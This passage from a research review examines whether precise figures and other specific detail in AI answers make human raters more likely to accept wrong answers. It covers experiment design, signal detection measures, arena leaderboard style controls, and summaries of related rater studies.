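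The main experiment needs 420 raters. Half see only general answers and half see only specific ones. Each rater judges one answer to each of the 24 questions, in random order. Eight of the answers are correct and complete, eight are incomplete and eight are wrong. Within each half, three equal groups see different versions of the answer to each question, so every version gets 70 verdicts. Raters choose between "correct and complete", "correct but missing something the person needs" and "wrong". They earn a small bonus for accuracy but get no feedback until the end, when the researcher also asks what they thought the study was about.

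Each half produces 1,680 verdicts on wrong answers. If the verdicts were independent, about 160 in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 45%. They aren't independent, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble one another, as do verdicts on the same question. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues ran a pilot with 57 people, simulated larger experiments from the results, and set a target of 300 participants. A researcher could do the same here before recruiting all 420.

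The same design can test the other four kinds of detail. Every answer keeps its general wording, such as "tens of centimetres", and gains one sentence. For one group of raters, that sentence is always filler. For each of the other four groups, it always contains one kind of detail: a supporting figure, an irrelevant figure, an invented figure or a source. With 210 raters per group, this version needs 1,050 raters.

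## How to measure whether raters are misled or merely more willing to agree

Suppose raters judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and accept 55% of the general ones but 70% of the specific ones. The 70% alone doesn't show how well raters tell right specific answers from wrong ones. They might accept 75% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones, which would mean they can barely tell them apart. Or they might accept 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they could check the exact figures. A higher average score on a five-point scale is ambiguous in the same way.

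For each kind of answer, a researcher therefore needs both the correct acceptance rate, H (for "hits"), and the false acceptance rate, F (for "false alarms").

### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory turns these two rates into separate measures of discrimination and response bias. It assumes that answers vary in how convincing they seem to the rater, following one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but the two curves overlap. The rater sets a threshold and accepts every answer that seems more convincing than that.

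Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the centres. If that midpoint is 0, right answers centre on d′/2 and wrong ones on −d′/2, so

z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. Therefore

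d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

When d′ is zero, raters accept wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative c means that they lean towards saying "correct".

The table gives three invented cases, again with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| | H | F | Average acceptance | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
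| Specific answers, if detail raises agreement alike | 80% | 52% | 66% | 64% | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| Specific answers, if detail hides errors | 75% | 65% | 70% | 55% | 0.29 | −0.53 |

Raters accept the most answers in the case where they judge worst.

If detail raises agreement with right and wrong answers alike, raters can still tell them apart as well as before, but they accept 12 more of every 100 wrong answers. An evaluation would still rank equally specific models in the right order, but it would seriously mislead if the models differed in detail. Raters would accept 66% of the answers from a specific model that is right half the time, the same share as from a general model that is right 87% of the time.

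A researcher who knows H and F can correct for this. If raters accept a share A of a model's answers, the share that is really right is

p = (A − F) / (H − F).

For the specific model, that is (0.66 − 0.52) / (0.80 − 0.52) = 0.50. Telling raters to be stricter could also work. If they moved their threshold until they accepted only 40% of wrong answers, they would still accept about 70% of right ones.

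Neither remedy helps much if detail hides errors. Raters who became strict enough to accept only 40% of wrong answers would accept only 51% of right ones. The correction would divide by 0.10 instead of 0.28, so an error of one percentage point in A would change the estimate by ten points. A specific model that is right half the time would do as well with these raters as a general model that is never wrong. Among equally specific models, a ten-point lead in accuracy would raise acceptance by only one point, compared with three points for general answers, so researchers would need roughly eight times as many verdicts to detect the lead.

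If only c changes, raters may have lowered their standards, as the name "response bias" suggests, or the figures may have misled them. An exact figure could make right and wrong answers look more convincing by the same amount, which would produce the same acceptance rates as a lower threshold. In either case, raters would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which can be checked with confidence ratings. For example, if Wen and colleagues moved their cut-off for acceptance from 50% confidence to 25% or 75%, they would get further pairs of H and F. If the curves are equally wide, every pair gives the same d′, apart from chance variation. Otherwise, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination.

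The same formulas work for incomplete answers if H is the share of complete answers that raters call complete and F is the share of incomplete answers that they call complete.

### The same test as a regression

In the 420-rater design, each person judges only eight right and eight wrong answers. A rater who rejects all eight wrong ones has an F of 0, and because z(0) is minus infinity, that rater has no finite d′. Pooling everyone's verdicts avoids this problem but distorts d′ when raters differ in strictness. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (c = 1) and the other lenient (c = −1). Together they accept 74% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. If detail made strict raters stricter and lenient raters more lenient, the pooled d′ would fall even though no one had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

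A regression avoids both problems by fitting all the verdicts at once while allowing for differences between raters and questions:

z(chance of acceptance) = b₀ + b₁·right + b₂·specific + b₃·right·specific + rater + question.

"Right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "specific" is 1 for a specific answer and 0 for a general one. Ignoring the rater and question terms, b₁ is d′ for general answers, which is 0.78 in the example. The interaction, b₃, is the change in d′ when answers are specific. In the example, it is 0.01 if detail raises agreement with right and wrong answers alike, and −0.49 if detail makes errors harder to spot.

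With this coding, b₂ is the effect of detail on wrong answers alone, 0.30 in one case and 0.64 in the other. Researchers can easily mistake it for the change in response bias. If they code right answers as ½ and wrong ones as −½, b₂ becomes that change, a fall in c of 0.31 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

The sign of a small interaction can also depend on the scale. When detail raises agreement with right and wrong answers alike, the gap between H and F shrinks from 30 to 28 percentage points, yet d′ rises slightly. This happens because the same difference in percentage points is a larger difference on the z scale when acceptance is close to 0% or 100%. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the verdicts and give little weight to an interaction that appears on only one scale.

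The interaction takes more data to detect than a rise in false acceptance. With 160 independent verdicts on wrong answers and 160 on right ones in each half of the experiment, the researcher would miss a fall in d′ from 0.78 to 0.29 about a third of the time. The full design would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.18 if all its verdicts were independent.

The rater and question terms allow acceptance rates to differ between raters and between questions. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on human reasoning, distinguishes such offsets, called random intercepts, from random slopes, which let the size of an effect vary too. Here the model should let the effect of detail vary by question, because an exact figure may make raters more likely to accept a wrong answer about Invar but not one about birthdays. The design can't show how the effect varies by rater, since no rater sees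 both general and specific answers.

### Why more raters can't replace more questions

Suppose that detail has no effect on false acceptance on average, but that its effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a researcher picks four questions at random, the average effect on those four has a standard deviation of 15/√4 = 7.5 points, so there is about an even chance that it exceeds 5 points in either direction. With 10,000 raters, the researcher would measure that average almost perfectly and might report a highly significant effect of detail, even though the result would be real only for those four questions and provide very little evidence about others.

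Adding raters reduces the error from differences between raters, but only adding questions reduces the error from differences between questions. The chance of an average effect beyond 5 points falls to about 10% with 24 questions and about 3.5% with 40.

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticized researchers in his own field for testing a handful of words and drawing conclusions about language in general, using statistics that allowed only for differences between people. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed in 2012 that social psychologists were making the same mistake with faces, stories and other materials, and recommended models that treat both people and materials as samples. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial on such models, explains that the materials in a study are only some of those the researcher could have used.

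An older solution is to analyse the data twice, once by person and once by item. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which discusses the problem in brain imaging, this is better than ignoring the items but still produces too many false positives. A single model with terms for both person and item is better.

Even that model supports conclusions only about questions and raters like those in the study. Forty questions about thermal expansion are a poor basis for a claim about medical answers, and a sample of engineers can't show how non-experts would judge.

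### What existing votes can add

Public voting sites cover far more questions than any experiment could, because almost every conversation brings a new one. But most of the answers have no label saying whether they are right or wrong, and nobody assigned their level of detail at random.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the best-known of these sites, already used the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that voters prefer A to B follows from the two strength scores, β_A and β_B:

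P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and add a constant, so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds terms for the way each answer looks:

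ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁·length + γ₂·headers + γ₃·lists + γ₄·bold.

Each term after the strengths is a difference between the two answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length by the combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. With style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

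Length has the largest of the 2024 coefficients that *RSI Arena* reprints, at 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeds 0.031. In an otherwise even comparison, a length advantage of one standard deviation therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the model, which hardly changed the result. In that model, length has a coefficient of 0.238 and no other feature exceeds 0.05 in either direction.

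Style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) from Arena, formerly LMArena, lists two more correction terms, added in May 2026 when the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One corrects for an advantage to the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

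In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for ranking answers based on web searches, because style had different effects on those answers. Its public archive now includes search rankings with and without style control. Search answers often contain citations and exact figures, so style coefficients from ordinary chat may be a poor guide to the answers in which specific detail is most common.

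### Adding a count of figures

A researcher could add a term for specific detail to the same equation. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with their full text, the votes, and counts of tokens and formatting. Its ranking software is also public and accepts extra terms of this kind.

The researcher would count the figures in each answer, leaving out computer code and the numbers that label items in a list. If answer A has six figures and answer B has two, the normalized difference is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. If neither has any, it is set to 0. Names and dates should have their own counts, because raters may respond to them differently. The researcher should also try the plain difference, because when B has no figures, the normalized difference is 1 whether A has one figure or twenty. The analysis should include only factual questions, because figures in a poem or a program serve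 other purposes.

The number of figures is what *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls a dynamic covariate, because it varies from answer to answer rather than being a fixed property of a competitor (here, a model). If each model's count stayed the same across its answers, the researcher could not use the plain difference in figures to separate their effect from the models' strengths.

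### Why the coefficient may mislead

Better models may be both more specific and more accurate, so voters who cared only about accuracy would tend to choose answers with more figures. The strengths in the Bradley–Terry model adjust for stable differences between models, but not for differences among one model's answers. A model may give exact figures mainly on questions it can answer, as people do, and vaguer replies on the rest.

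Suppose two equally strong models each give a specific answer when they know a subject well and a vaguer one when they don't. Specific answers are right 70% of the time and vague ones 50%. When exactly one answer is right, voters choose it 80% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. They pay no attention to figures. The specific answer alone is right in 35% of pairs and the vague one alone in 15%, so the specific answer wins

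0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 56%

of the votes. That is as large as the advantage of a one-standard-deviation difference in length in 2024, and none of it comes from voters being impressed by detail.

Controlling for length can hide part of the effect of detail, because figures and the sentences around them make an answer longer. Suppose that adding figures raises the log-odds of winning by 0.20, of which 0.08 comes from the extra length. If the regression includes length, the coefficient for figures would be 0.12. This measures how much figures persuade at a given length, but it understates what a developer would gain by letting the language model add them. If the regression omits length, the coefficient also includes the effect of explanations and examples that tend to accompany figures.

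Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, show how much such estimates depend on the other variables in the statistical model. They analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous AI models. On its own, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure was 19% when the other formatting features were included. In a slightly smaller set of votes, it fell from 20% to 11% when they added measures of length and language. They warn that length may reflect completeness, in which case controlling for it removes some of the quality that voters rightly reward.

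More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, even after controlling for length. The researchers did not count figures or names, but these seldom repeat within a short passage, so an answer full of them will tend to have a varied vocabulary. Specific detail could therefore explain some of the 17%, but better writing could equally explain it.

The full set of controls moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted rankings did not match outside tests of ability any more clearly than the raw ones. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. Adding the other controls to formatting raised the share of individual votes classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%.

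Smaller sets of votes give less stable coefficients. *RSI Arena* estimated coefficients for two rounds of voting held within weeks of each other. The coefficient for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394, while the one for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. Each estimate had a wide margin of error, and the models had changed between rounds. A coefficient for figures estimated from about a thousand votes would be no more reliable.

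The votes are also not all independent. The longest session in LMArena's data contains 118 votes, presumably from one person. Zilinskas and colleagues could not link votes by the same user, so their margins of error may be too narrow. An analysis of how figures affect votes should group the votes by person, or at least by session.

It would help more to have experts mark the answers to a few thousand factual questions as right or wrong. The researcher could then add a term for accuracy and an interaction between accuracy and figures, which would show whether figures help wrong answers as much as right ones. This wouldn't show that the figures themselves caused the effect, because a model that gives a figure may also explain the subject more clearly.

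Li and colleagues acknowledge that style control is observational and hope to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Similar trials could work for detail. When a model answers a factual question, the site could randomly show either a general or a specific version of the answer next to the rival's. The visitor would vote as usual, then say whether each answer was correct.

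## What experiments on detail in AI answers have found

No published experiment appears to have varied only the precision of the figures in right and wrong AI answers and then asked non-experts which answers were correct. The closest experiments each did part of this. Wu and colleagues varied detail, but the AI never gave a wrong answer to their factual questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used both right and wrong answers, but added or removed whole explanations. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) also compared right and wrong answers, but both were about equally precise.

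### Detail and changes of belief

In Wu and colleagues' preregistered experiment, 304 people in the United States each judged 12 factual statements and 12 matters of opinion. They rated their belief on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement), read an AI response, and then rated it again. They could not choose 50%, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers recorded a switch if someone crossed the midpoint, and a shift as the number of points the belief moved towards the AI's position. For example, moving from 40% to 70% on a statement the AI supported counted as a switch and a shift of 30 points.

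The odds of a switch were 2.4 times as high after a detailed response as after one with little detail. If 30% of people would switch after a response with little detail, about 51% would switch after a detailed one. Detail also made the average shift 3.7 points larger (margin of error about ±2.3 points). Both estimates strictly apply only to responses in a hesitant tone, because that tone is the baseline in the statistical model and the effect of detail can differ for other tones.

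The paper reports an average shift of 11.6 points for both levels of detail. This must be a misprint, because the averages for the three tones imply an overall average of about 13.1. If 11.6 is correct for low detail, the average for high detail was about 14.7. That gap of roughly 3 points would be consistent with the model's estimate.

Tone made at least as much difference as detail. People's beliefs shifted by 10.6 points after hesitant responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones with words such as "undoubtedly". Detailed responses in the neutral tone, which Wu and colleagues call medium confidence, changed beliefs most. Detail and tone did not interact significantly, so this combination probably did best because each feature helped separately. Chatbots tend to write this way by default. The model that produced the responses left out words like "might" unless the researchers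 asked for them.

When asked after each response which side the AI had taken, people were wrong about equally often with low detail (350 times) and high detail (362 times). This suggests that detailed responses did not move people further simply by making the AI's side clearer. Detail made more difference to people whose initial belief was weak, as most raters' beliefs would be on a question about bridges. People noticed little of detail's effect on them, rating the AI's influence on their judgement at 62.0 out of 100 for detailed responses and 59.1 for the others.

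These results can't be credited to specific detail alone, because the detailed responses had more citations, key facts and statistics, and citations or the number of claims may persuade people by themselves. The estimates also combine factual statements with opinions, although people shifted further on facts (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9).

The results also can't show whether detail misleads anyone, because the AI always argued for the correct side of factual statements. The share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On opinions, the AI argued for either side, and neither was correct. Detail might be just as persuasive in wrong answers, but an experiment needs to test this. Wu and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, so it would be unwise to assume that detail has the same effect in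 true and false answers.

The participants may also have been more willing than most people to believe an AI. Before the experiment, 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual statements right. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but because the AI was always right, it also removes anyone who persistently rejected what the AI said.

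As in the political studies, people's belief in an answer can rise a lot without their accepting it. Someone who goes from 20% to 45% confident that an answer is correct would still mark it wrong.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring a false acceptance rate. In a preregistered experiment, they gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them wrongly, and the participants never learned which. With only two options, agreeing with Theta amounted to marking its answer correct.

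Some of Theta's answers were a single sentence, while others continued with an explanation in a paragraph of up to 180 words. For example, after "No, not more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil," Theta might add that Brazil has roughly 213 million people and the continent about 440 million. Both kinds of answer came with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw every combination once.

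| Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept 12 questions that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more likely. This left little room for an explanation to increase agreement with wrong answers. Questions on which people were guessing would have been a better test.

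Explanations still raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Averaged over answers with and without sources, agreement rose from about 70% to 79% when Theta was right and from 73% to 80% when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, explanations mostly changed response bias, with little sign of a change in discrimination. For wrong answers, agreement rose 8.7 points with sources and 4.6 points without, though the 4.6-point rise could be chance if taken alone.

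Kim and colleagues also report that explanations made people's own answers more accurate when Theta was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This follows from the general rise in agreement, because anyone who agrees with a wrong answer has answered wrongly. By itself, it doesn't show that explanations hide errors.

The effect was much larger when people rated how well Theta had justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. People therefore thought the explanations for wrong answers were just as good as those for right ones. The rating for wrong answers nearly doubled, but agreement with them rose by less than five points. Pedersen's politicians similarly looked more competent when they used figures, but they hardly changed anyone's mind about GM food. Researchers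 who ask only for a quality score could therefore badly misjudge how often people would accept a wrong answer.

Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points on average and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. Unlike the random citations in Ding and colleagues' study, these links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. People clicked on them about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% for those who saw no links. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful or doubtful they already were.

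Specific detail can also expose an error, as expected from the argument from checkability. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Brazil was said to hold more than two-thirds of South Americans, but the populations given, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Another had skin as a wetter body part than lungs, but listed skin as 64% water and lungs as 83%. The third included the claim that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs, but also mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

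People agreed with 69.7% of these contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Some readers evidently did the sum, including one who pointed out that two-thirds "would imply 66%". But the agreement rate was only slightly below the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation. There were only three contradictory explanations, which the researchers found in the material rather than planned, so the questions may also explain some of the difference between contradictory and consistent explanations.

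These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because an explanation adds length, claims and reasoning as well as figures and names. Every participant also saw both kinds of answer, which may have made the short ones look worse by comparison. Twenty-eight people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that "One sentence answers felt incomplete".

### When wrong answers are as exact as right ones

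Warren and colleagues avoided that kind of comparison by showing each of 5,151 American adults just one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The conversation was about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was right in some versions and wrong in others. Most versions also had an indicator beneath or within the answer, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a set of source icons.

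The wrong answers were about as specific as the right ones, so a reader who didn't know the subject could not have told them apart by how exact they were. The block's correct acceleration was 2 metres per second squared, and the wrong answer gave 8 because it multiplied instead of dividing. The correct starting dose of labetalol was 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong answer gave 500 mg.

Before learning the truth, people rated the right answers 3.78 for accuracy on a five-point scale and the wrong ones 3.63. If we picked at random one person who had seen the right answer and one who had seen the wrong answer, the first would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Answers shown with a high-confidence indicator were rated 3.77 and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62, an equally large difference, although the researchers had assigned the indicators without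 regard to whether the answers were right.

People also rated whether the chatbot had given them enough information to evaluate the answer's accuracy, with averages of 3.44 for right answers and 3.37 for wrong ones. People who saw a wrong answer felt almost as able to judge it, but most of them can't have been, given how they rated its accuracy. A rater's sense of having enough information is therefore a poor safeguard against precise but wrong answers. The experiment had no vague answers for comparison, so it can't show that precision caused this feeling.

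The physics answers, which set out a formula and each step of the calculation, scored highest for sufficient information (3.54). The drug answers scored lowest (3.31) despite being full of doses. This suggests that figures alone don't impress people, but the difference is hard to interpret because people may also demand more of medical advice, and the drug answers gave figures without any reasoning that a reader could follow.

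One part of the experiment varied something like precision, but in the confidence indicator rather than the answer. Some people saw a label of "high" or "low" confidence, and others saw 85% or 30%. In earlier interviews with eight users, most had preferred percentages, which they considered more exact. But in the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any indicator, significantly below the labels. The comparison is imperfect because "30%" may sound worse than "low", but this is another case in which an exact number did not raise credibility.

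The study had a very large sample but only three questions, each with one right and one wrong version. Whether people can spot a wrong answer depends on what is wrong with it, so the small gap in perceived accuracy might be considerably wider with other mistakes. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond when an AI declines to answer, participants rated genuine answers well above invented ones, by 0.82 points for a typical person.

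### The missing experiment

Marketing researchers have come closest to testing numerical precision by itself. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies of how consumers respond to precise and imprecise numbers from an AI. Precise numbers led to better evaluations and stronger intentions to act, and trust appeared to explain the effect. In one study, the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was, which suggests that consumers did not credit precision blindly. Raters could be similarly discerning only if they had some way to notice that an answer was inaccurate. The studies also predate ChatGPT, and evaluating a recommendation is different from judging whether a claim is true. *To be precise (imprecise) in utilitarian (hedonic) contexts* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also examined consumers' reactions to AI recommendations.

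Newer experiments leave the same gap. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) compares a precise style with a supportive one, so a difference in how readily people follow the advice could come from either. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) varies how much an AI elaborates in one experiment and examines its accuracy in another. Testing whether elaboration helps wrong answers as much as right ones would require varying both in the same experiment.

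A study that does all this may exist under another name, since psychologists, computer scientists and marketing researchers use different terms for precision. Such a study would not be especially hard to run. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave people the same news stories with either precise or round numbers. They tested memory and estimation, and people who had read the round numbers later came closer to the precise values. Varying the numbers in the same way in right and wrong AI answers, then asking people whether each answer is correct, would supply most of the missing evidence.

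Until someone does this, the research on human speakers is the best evidence on precision alone. It gives good reason to expect that a precise figure will make an answer sound more confident, and some reason to expect that raters will then prefer that answer to a vaguer one. It also suggests that the effect will be smaller when raters distrust the source.

We can't tell from that research how many more wrong answers raters would accept, or whether right answers would gain as much. The effect may not extend to chatbots, since extra digits made no detectable difference in Zhang and Schwarz's experiment when a computer program had produced the price.

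Kim and colleagues found that adding a whole explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 to 9 points, but this doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of a single figure. An explanation can also reveal an error, as the one about Brazil did, and most people already accepted the wrong answers without an explanation, which left less room for an increase. One plausible figure might have a larger effect on a question where raters have no idea of the answer.

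The table sets the main experiments on language models' answers beside the missing one.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Wrong answers? | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Citations, facts and statistics together; tone | Claim being judged; accuracy of factual answers | None to factual questions | Change of belief; perceived influence |
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy; explanation; sources | Question; one-sentence answer before any explanation | Half | Agreement; confidence; quality of justification |
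| Warren and colleagues | Accuracy; topic; confidence and source indicators | Approximate level of detail within each topic | Yes | Perceived accuracy; sufficiency of information; trust |
| Ding and colleagues | Number and relevance of citations | Limit of three sentences per answer | Not varied | Trust |
| Missing experiment | Precision of the decisive figure; accuracy | Length, tone, citations and number of claims | Half | Whether non-experts judge the answer correct |

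## Whether expertise, time and evidence protect raters

An engineer who works out the expansion for herself will reject both "483 mm" and "about half a metre". Raters without her training may do better with more time, a handbook to consult or a different form to fill in. But these protections can help people catch errors without making them less susceptible to detail. Suppose again that 30% of raters accept the vague wrong answer and 45% accept the precise one. If doubling their time cut these figures to 20% and 35%, they would make fewer mistakes, but the precise answer's acceptance rate would still be 15 points higher. Most of the evidence is about catching errors in general, so we have to infer what it means for specific detail.

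### Expertise

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, either correctly or with deliberate errors, in about 100 or 50 words. Then 377 crowdworkers and 20 people the researchers call experts chose between pairs of answers. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same scale as most leaderboards.

Crowdworkers' choices gave short correct answers a rating of 970 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 937. At those ratings, a correct answer beats a badly wrong one only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Experts' choices gave ratings of 1,029 and 832, which means the correct answer wins about 76% of the time.

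However, the experts qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the researchers left out questions that needed special knowledge. The experts also spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers could vote after 20 seconds. The difference may therefore come from care or education rather than subject expertise.

The wrong answers in this study also tended to be more specific. Asked how to deal with stress, GPT-4 correctly recommended regular exercise and enough sleep. The version with major errors recommended 10 cups of coffee a day and the seminars of an invented Dr Monty Farquhar. Such details may have made the wrong answers more appealing to crowdworkers, especially as "the level of detail" was one of the criteria for judging. But the study had no equally detailed right answers for comparison.

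A second result is also better evidence about care than about knowledge. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) planted errors in summaries of science-fiction stories by swapping names or reversing statements, then asked people whether a highlighted clause matched the story. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Crowdworkers were right 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, even though they held the recruiting site's "Master's" qualification. Both groups had the story in front of them, and following it took no specialist knowledge.

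A swapped name is as specific as the name it replaces, so raters could not find these errors by looking for vagueness. The freelancers evidently compared the summaries with the stories, which many crowdworkers did badly or not at all.

Medicine provides a better test of subject knowledge. *MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, appeared in 2026 but used answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model. Thirty people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 without judged 500 answers to health questions. About three quarters of the answers in the collection were deliberately wrong. On questions that medical experts had written, people with the degrees judged 81% of answers correctly and those without judged 67% correctly. On longer questions that the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, the figures fell to 59% and 51%.

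Those last scores are poor, since someone who called every answer wrong would have been right about 70% of the time. Macro-F1, a fairer measure, runs from 0 to 1 and weights performance on right and wrong answers equally. The medical group averaged 0.70 and the laypeople 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.56, though that is weak evidence about current models.

The size of the medical group's advantage is uncertain. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.83 between medical experts and the intended labels. Kappa can't exceed the share of matching verdicts, so this figure and the accuracy scores can't both describe the same verdicts. The medical group checked answers on reference sites such as UpToDate and the NHS website, so knowledge was not their only advantage.

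An expert can compare a precise figure with her own estimate, which should reduce the influence of detail more than careful reading alone would. Experts also seem to look harder for factual errors, judging by the reasons they gave Xu and colleagues. But a structural engineer who sees at once that 483 mm is too much may not know that a survey of 312 bridges never took place. She might even find the survey more persuasive than a layperson would, because it resembles the evidence she normally uses.

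### Time and sources

More time helps a rater if she can use it to look up what she doesn't know, such as how steel expands, but studies seldom separate the effect of time from the effect of having sources to consult. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes and a passage to consult, while Agarwal and colleagues' raters had an average of 2.4 minutes per answer and could search the web. Neither study gave people different time limits for the same task.

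Krishna and colleagues' timings suggest that a tight time limit would do most harm when a rater is new to the material. When freelancers judged the clauses of a summary one after another, the median time per clause was 115.6 seconds for the first five and 41.4 seconds over all of them. They apparently spent much of the early time getting to know the story, and then judged later clauses quickly. A rater whose topic changes with every new answer, say from bridges to tax law, has to spend that initial time again on each one.

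In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what material raters should be given to check an AI's statements. They used three articles about threatened species and 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. On average, 30% of the statements were wrong. They randomly assigned 162 people in the United States to check the statements against the full article, three passages selected by a search method, or a language model's explanation.

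The paper reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted the statements. The two acceptance rates in the table follow from these by arithmetic.

| What people could consult | Time per correct verdict | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

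People with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong statements as people with the article. They were no less confident in their verdicts, and they had more trust in the AI that had extracted the statements.

These rates give a d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0 in every group, so people could tell right statements from wrong ones about equally well. Response bias went from −0.35 with the article to about −1.2 with the explanation, which means the explanation mainly made people readier to say "correct". This had little effect on accuracy here because most statements were right, and overall accuracy (86%, 83% and 81%) did not differ significantly between groups. If half the statements had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong statements at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been about 82% with the article or the passages and 69% with the explanation.

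The instructions may have made the explanation more persuasive than it deserved. People read that "a different AI" would check each statement and say whether it thought the statement was correct, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the statement. The AI sometimes objected anyway, and people would probably have accepted even more of the wrong statements if it had always defended them.

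Irons and colleagues edited the wrong statements to be about as specific as the right ones. According to one article, feeding predators elsewhere reduced attacks on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%. In the corresponding wrong statement, breeding success rose 35% and sightings of predators fell 70%. People with the article or the passages could catch false figures like these, but the study can't show whether they would have caught vague errors equally often.

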